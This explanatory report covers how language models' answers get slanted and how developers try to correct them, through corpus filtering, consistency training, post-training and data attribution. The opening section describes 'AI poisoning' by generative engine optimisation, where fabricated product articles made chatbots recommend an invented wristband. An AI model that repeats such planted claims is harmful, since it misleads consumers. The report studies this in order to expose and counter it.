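Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is marketing meant to make AI systems mention or recommend a client. It includes ordinary work such as putting accurate product details on a company's website. Unlike the labelled advertisements that OpenAI began testing below ChatGPT's answers in February 2026, any effect of GEO appears in the answer itself.

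The best-documented case of deceptive GEO comes from China Central Television, the state broadcaster, which investigated the trade for its consumer rights programme on 15 March 2026. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* reproduces the report. An industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System and invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level" battery life. The program wrote more than ten promotional articles with made-up customers and ratings, and posted two of them to accounts the insider had prepared.

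Two hours later, the insider asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9. The chatbot repeated the invented features and recommended the wristband for older people and health enthusiasts. Its source was an article the insider had posted that morning. Over three days, the insider published eleven articles, presented as eight expert tests, two industry rankings and one user's review. When the insider then asked for a smart health wristband without naming a product, two chatbots included the Apollo-9 among their top suggestions.

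The first answer must have come through retrieval, since the article was only hours old. It is less surprising than the second, because the insider's articles were the only text about the Apollo-9. The product was a complete data void, like the invented details in some Kremlin stories. The second result matters more because real wristbands were competing for the recommendation. However, the broadcaster did not report how many chatbots the insider tried or how often the trick failed.

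An experiment suggests that attempts to influence AI search tools often fail when other text on the topic exists. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly did not achieve this.

Rewriting a page may not help much either. Monaco and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rewrite product pages in three ways that GEO advisers recommend, without changing any facts. The rewrites raised a page by an average of only 0.02 places out of five. The false clinical trials in Chu and Hou's experiment had a large effect because they added apparent evidence. If both results hold more widely, sellers can gain more by lying than by making honest changes of style, which would be an unhealthy incentive. However,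 both experiments gave the models the product text directly, so neither tested whether GEO helps a search engine find a page.

Marketers are selling a service, so their statements show what they intend but not whether they succeed. In the broadcast, a manager surnamed Wang claimed more than 200 clients in a year and a place in the top three on any platform. Li, who runs the Liqing system, said that every business hopes its rivals won't "poison" AI while it does so itself, and that his trade could also damage a competitor's reputation. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) reports that such firms try to prove their results by asking a chatbot the same question before and after a campaign. They consider the job basically done if the client's brand now appears. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the brand could appear by chance.

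Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the trade had continued after the broadcast under names such as "source management", and that the broadcast had made more people aware of it. Smaller brands and makers of health devices and cosmetics were among the most eager customers. China Media Project (2026), an independent research group, cites three-month subscriptions costing between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). The consultancy iiMedia put the Chinese market at 34.9 billion yuan in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*. That estimate covers the whole GEO business and does not show how much of it is deceptive.

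China Media Project also points out that the campaign against "AI poisoning" has a political side. In the days and months before the broadcast, party publications and the Ministry of State Security warned of "value infiltration", hostile forces and models biased towards Western views. The danger to consumers is real, but the authorities could use the same vocabulary to justify removing text they dislike. The group's description of the technique as "embedding hidden instructions" does not fit the Apollo-9 demonstration, in which the articles were ordinary text that anyone could read.

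Chinese law already covers the crudest practices. Chen and Zhu (2026) explain in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that inventing rankings or expert tests can breach rules on advertising and unfair competition, even without proof that a chatbot used them. A company that floods the web with true but one-sided claims is a harder case. Pentzek (2026) reports in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* that China now also has voluntary standards for the GEO industry, which cover contracts, prices, measurement and manipulation.

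None of these cases shows that GEO has changed what a model learned in training. The articles could still enter a later web crawl, but post-training might remove much of their effect, as it did in the larger models that Graf and colleagues tested. Marketers who want quick results also have little reason to wait for the next model.

### Industry-funded text on health and climate

A drug company that pays for a review article, or an oil company that funds a report on climate policy, may influence a model's answers without hiring a GEO firm. These texts are often well written and credited to experts, so a quality filter is likely to keep them. None of the experiments and audits described here tested whether such texts change models' answers about health or climate.

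The closest evidence comes from Chu and Hou's invented clinical trials, but these concerned skincare and appeared in the prompt rather than the training data. Industry-funded research is often real and may be accurate, so an experiment would have to separate the effect of the funding from that of the findings. Researchers could train one copy of a model on industry-funded reviews of a set of drugs and another on independent reviews of the same drugs, then compare both models' answers with the results of the underlying trials.

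## Trials of filtering and other remedies

The most direct remedy for slanted training text is to leave it out. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, did this for TildeOpen, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages, which it described in March 2026. Other developers have added text, trained models to give similar answers in every language, or corrected slant in post-training. Few of them have measured how the remedy affected answers on contested political questions.

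### How Tilde filtered Russian text

Tilde's researchers argue in *TildeOpen LLM* that Russian law skews what people write about the war in Ukraine and LGBT subjects. Since March 2022, anyone who publicly opposes the war has risked up to 15 years in prison, so a crawl of Russian pages about the war contains mostly the state's view.

They first filtered by source, dropping domains in every language that were on public blacklists or their own blacklists. These included outlets under EU sanctions and sites that Latvia's media regulator restricts. They describe complying with the official restrictions as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. But the EU rules they cite prohibit broadcasting and distributing the outlets' content, and they don't explain why training a model would count as either.

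The remaining Russian text contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they also filtered it by topic. They used a program to sort the documents into 200 groups, based on which words tend to occur together, and deleted the groups with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Russian remained the fifth-largest language in the corpus, with 77.5 billion tokens.

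The second filter sorts texts by subject, regardless of the position they take. An exile's essay against the invasion uses many of the same words as a defence of it, so both may end up in a deleted group. Tilde's researchers concede they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums. The model has to learn about the war mainly from texts in other languages.

TildeOpen's developers showed that a large corpus can be filtered this way, but they did not measure whether the filter changed any of the model's answers. Training took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, so a second, unfiltered model for comparison was too expensive, and they found no suitable bias tests for most of the model's languages. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda.

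Only Russian text went through the topic filter, for the stated reason that writers in the other languages can and do express a range of views. That reason is less convincing for some languages than for others. In Li and colleagues' count, state media supply a larger share of web pages in Turkish (3.4%) and Serbian than in Russian, and most of those pages come from government-controlled outlets. But Russia's criminal penalties also affect what private citizens publish, which a count of state media does not measure.

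### What a filter removes by mistake

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose 5% of a corpus of a million documents is propaganda, and a filter catches 90% of the propaganda but wrongly removes 2% of everything else.

| | Propaganda | Other documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed | 45,000 | 19,000 | 64,000 |
| Kept | 5,000 | 931,000 | 936,000 |

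Filtering reduces propaganda from 5% of the corpus to about 0.5%. But about 30% of the removed documents (19,000 of 64,000) are legitimate, because even a small error rate produces many errors across 950,000 documents.

The filter would be far more likely to mistakenly delete an honest article about the war than a recipe. If only 38,000 of the legitimate documents are about the war and all the mistakes fall on them, the filter deletes half of them. Even then, if all the propaganda is also about the war, its share of the text on that subject drops from 57% to 21%.

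Critics can rightly object that filtering is itself political selection, since whoever designs the filter decides which 64,000 documents to remove. The 19,000 mistakes make this a serious objection. But no unselected corpus is available, and a developer that keeps the Russian text unchanged accepts the political selection made by Russian prosecutors.

That reply justifies correcting a known distortion, but not every filter. China's standard for training data also screens sources and uses keyword lists, to shield the ruling party from criticism. A developer has a better case for filtering if it publishes its criteria and error rates, applies the same test to every government, and removes text because it is false or scripted by a state, not because of its subject. Tilde published its criteria but no error rates.

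### Error rates in practice

In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) measured how well such filters recognise Russian propaganda. They collected pages that search engines returned for queries about twenty pro-Kremlin narratives in nine languages. Trained coders judged whether each of 2,183 pages supported the narrative in question and found that 18% did.

A blacklist of propaganda sites caught only 35% of the pages that supported the narrative, and 57% of the pages it flagged did not support it. Most of the pages it missed were on mainstream news, government or similar sites. One was a commentary arguing that sanctions hurt Europe instead of Russia, published in the German newspaper *taz*, which no reasonable blacklist would include.

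Language models that read the text did better. GPT-5.4 found 69% of the supporting pages, and 73% of its flags were correct. Smaller models often mistook a page that discussed a narrative for one that endorsed it. This error is especially harmful in a training filter because it removes journalism that explains propaganda.

The published figures imply that GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 5.5% of legitimate pages. At those rates, the hypothetical corpus would still be 1.7% propaganda after filtering, and 60% of what the filter removed would be legitimate. The filter should make fewer mistakes on a real corpus, because most of its pages have nothing to do with Russia, while the test pages all came from searches on Kremlin themes.

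People also disagree about what counts. The coders disagreed on 25% of the pages about whether Russia's economy can prosper despite sanctions, but on only 4% of those about whether gay soldiers weaken Ukraine's army. A filter can be fairly reliable on concrete claims, but for arguments there may be no agreed answer to check it against.

### A Ukrainian filter and an outside audit

Lapa, a Ukrainian version of Google's Gemma 3, is one of the few filtered models that outsiders have tested. Its volunteer developers started with propaganda claims that disinformation specialists had paired with rebuttals, and used other models to generate more pairs. Project leader Yuriy Paniv explains in dev.ua's *One and a half times faster than Gemma 3* that they trained a classifier on these pairs and used it to filter the text they added to Gemma's training. They also trained the model on fact-based answers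 to the claims.

The Lapa LLM team filtered 35 billion tokens, but according to Paniv, Google had already trained Gemma on 6 trillion, too many for anyone to check by hand. The team's launch announcement reports that tests on propaganda showed the filtering was effective, but gives no figures.

*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026), an outside audit, found the opposite of what one would expect. It presented Lapa, Gemma 3 and two other versions of Gemma with ten pairs of opposing positions, for example that Ukraine's 2013–14 Euromaidan was a popular protest or that it was an American-organised coup. Each model had to divide 100% between the Kremlin's position and the factual one. The table shows the average share given to the factual position when the models were asked in Russian for a detailed analysis.

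| Model | Made for | Factual position |
|---|---|---|
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Gemma 3 | General use | 70% |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |

Lapa was also below the four-model average by 12 points in Ukrainian and 9.5 in English. On whether Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", Lapa gave the factual position 30% in Russian, while the Russian-oriented Saiga gave it 95% and called the opposing arguments propaganda.

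The audit does not prove that the filter backfired, because Lapa differs from Gemma in its added text, vocabulary and post-training. Kamińska and Klynina do not know the cause but suspect that the added Ukrainian text contained little political argument. The filter might also have removed articles that quote Russian claims to refute them. The audit covered only ten narratives, and the percentages it made the models give are a crude measure. In one answer, Gemma wrote that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation was much stronger, then gave that position 35%. Still, the result is a good reason not to accept a developer's assurance that its filter works.

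Filtering a training corpus also has no effect on what a chatbot looks up. A developer could filter both the corpus and the pages a chatbot looks up with the open list of Li and colleagues, which covers 1,183 state media sites across seven degrees of state control. But dropping every controlled outlet would delete about 10% of the Uyghur web text, and would also remove Al Jazeera and Voice of America.

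### Repeating text and adding sources

A developer can also give scarce text more weight. When training its model TildeOpen, Tilde repeated text in small languages up to about two and a half times and used equal amounts of text from each language at the start and end of training. Professional editors found fewer than one error per 100 words in TildeOpen's Latvian, compared with three for EuroLLM, a rival European model, and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. However, TildeOpen scored lower than Gemma 2 on a translated American test of general knowledge, with 59.9% against 69.3%.

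Repeating training text can make a model more fluent, but it cannot add missing viewpoints. If 5% of the text in a language is propaganda, the share is still 5% after the developer repeats all the text twice.

None of the studies described here has rebalanced left- and right-leaning documents in a training corpus and then tested the model's answers. Ceron and colleagues found that existing filters have little effect on the political content of a corpus, so a developer would need a filter designed for rebalancing. By their published counts, equalizing the numbers in Dolma 3 would require discarding about 43% of the left-leaning documents or using each right-leaning document an average of 1.77 times.

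New sources can fill a gap in training data. In January 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, in *Be part of the history of Ukrainian artificial intelligence*, asked businesses, schools and cultural institutions for Ukrainian texts to train a national model, which it is developing with the telecoms company Kyivstar. The plan has no results so far. It also gives a government a say in a model's sources, so outsiders would need to know which texts the government accepts and rejects.

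Adding propaganda from rival states may make a model's answers more consistent without making them more accurate. In the retrieval experiment by Li and colleagues, models either read state media from one country in a territorial dispute or chose from the state media of all the claimants. When they could choose from all the claimants' media, their answers were more consistent across languages but agreed less with Wikipedia. The experiment did not involve training, but a training corpus that mixes rival state media could have the same problem.

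### Making answers consistent across languages

If a chatbot is more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English, its developer can train it to give the same answer in both. Models differ widely in how consistent they are across languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote on Swiss ballot measures, in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, while Mistral did so on 50%.

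*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on three small models. The most dependable was direct consistency optimisation, which trains a model to rank the possible answers in the same order in every language, without indicating which is correct. When models were trained on all languages together, this method raised consistency by 7 to 20 points on tests of facts, academic knowledge and common sense, and it also raised accuracy.

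Another method treats the model's English answer as the correct one. It raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 by 18 points on the factual test but lowered it by 13 on the common-sense test. On political questions, this method would replace whatever slant the model has in Chinese with its slant in English.

The gains carried over poorly to other tasks unless the answers had the same format. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) likewise found that direct consistency optimisation made answers more consistent than the other methods did, but the improvement did not carry over to free-form answers, which chatbot users mostly get. Some questions, such as whether to tip in a restaurant, deserve different answers in different languages. On such questions, Qi and colleagues found no systematic harm in multiple-choice tests, but small losses in accuracy when models answered freely in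 languages other than English.

Neither comparison used contested political questions, so they don't show whether these methods would close the gap on China. A model can also give the same wrong answer in every language, which is why *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) proposes measuring consistency separately from accuracy. A developer that reports only consistency could be spreading propaganda from one language to the others.

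### Correcting slant in post-training

Post-training is much cheaper than building a new corpus. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) used about a thousand prompts to reduce political slant in Qwen3-14B. Their test gives a model the same request about each of two opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. An LLM judge scores whether the tone and framing of the two answers match, and separately how helpful each answer is.

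The training rewards both balance and helpfulness because a model rewarded only for balance could keep its tone consistent by hedging every answer, and one rewarded only for helpfulness could adopt whatever slant the user asks for. In the part that trains framing, the program multiplies the balance score by the helpfulness score, so a useless answer earns no reward, however balanced it is.

| Model | Matching tone and framing | Helpfulness |
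|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The improvement is large, and Phan and colleagues sensibly used different judges for training (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and testing (GPT-5.5). The comparison with commercial models favours their method, though, because only their model was trained for this kind of test. The helpfulness score also averages the two sides, so it does not show whether a model helps them equally. A model that always helped the left but helped the right only half the time would score 75%, the same as one that helped each side 75% of the time. A score of 95% leaves little room for such a difference.

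The more serious problem is the standard of balance. For each subject, Gemini wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and the judge gave the highest score to answers midway between them. This standard may suit a question about gun control, but when one side is wrong about a fact, the midpoint is wrong too. Most of the subjects came from American politics, so the results are weak evidence about a slant towards a foreign government.

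Post-training cannot supply facts that the corpus lacks, and it can leave partisan structure in place, as *The Neutral Mask* found in Llama 3.1. Editing the model's internal numbers is no more reliable, since removing the partisan direction neutralised only some of the answers Tam tested.

### Tracing an answer to its training documents

Tracing a model's answers to its training data could help a developer find where a slant came from, though it would not remove the slant. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracing tool that the Allen Institute for AI offers with its Olmo models. The tool searches the whole training corpus, 3.2 billion documents for one model, for passages that match the answer word for word. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance, all in about 4.5 seconds.

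If an Olmo model called China a "people's democracy", a user could see which documents contain the surrounding words and often which website they came from. A match would not prove those documents caused the answer. The tool also misses paraphrases, so it is better at finding a copied slogan than an attitude learned from thousands of differently worded articles.

Influence functions try to identify which documents caused an answer by estimating how it would change if the developer removed one document and retrained the model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked such estimates by retraining small models without the sentences that taught a grammatical rule or a fact. The documents that the methods flagged were relevant on average, but did not always contain the rule or fact. They cite earlier work on larger models, in which documents supporting a fact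 appeared among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Different attribution methods can also point to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim, for example about which publisher's text shaped a model. *DebugLM* (2026) instead trains the model to name the dataset behind an answer. This requires the developer to label the data before training, and it doesn't identify individual documents.

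### Who can check a remedy

A developer can check nearly everything. It can read a random sample of the text its filter deleted. It can also train two small models, one on the filtered text and one on the unfiltered text, give both the same post-training, and compare their answers. Tilde could not afford a second full-sized model, but two small ones would cost far less. A developer can also switch off web search to test whether retrieval affects the answers.

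To judge a filter, a regulator would need a sample of the deleted documents and the results of a paired training experiment, but the disclosure rules in the EU and California require neither.

What outsiders can check depends on what the developer publishes. Anyone can download TildeOpen and question it about the war in Russian and Latvian, but without an unfiltered version to compare, they cannot tell whether the filter caused a good result. Lapa LLM's *Release of SOTA Ukrainian LLM and Datasets* provides more, including the classifier for manipulative text and two sets of pretraining documents, one of higher and one of lower quality. An auditor could label a few hundred of these documents by hand and estimate how often the classifier is wrong. With a closed commercial model, an auditor can compare answers across languages and political sides, but cannot tell whether a change came from the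 corpus, post-training or a rule the company added later.
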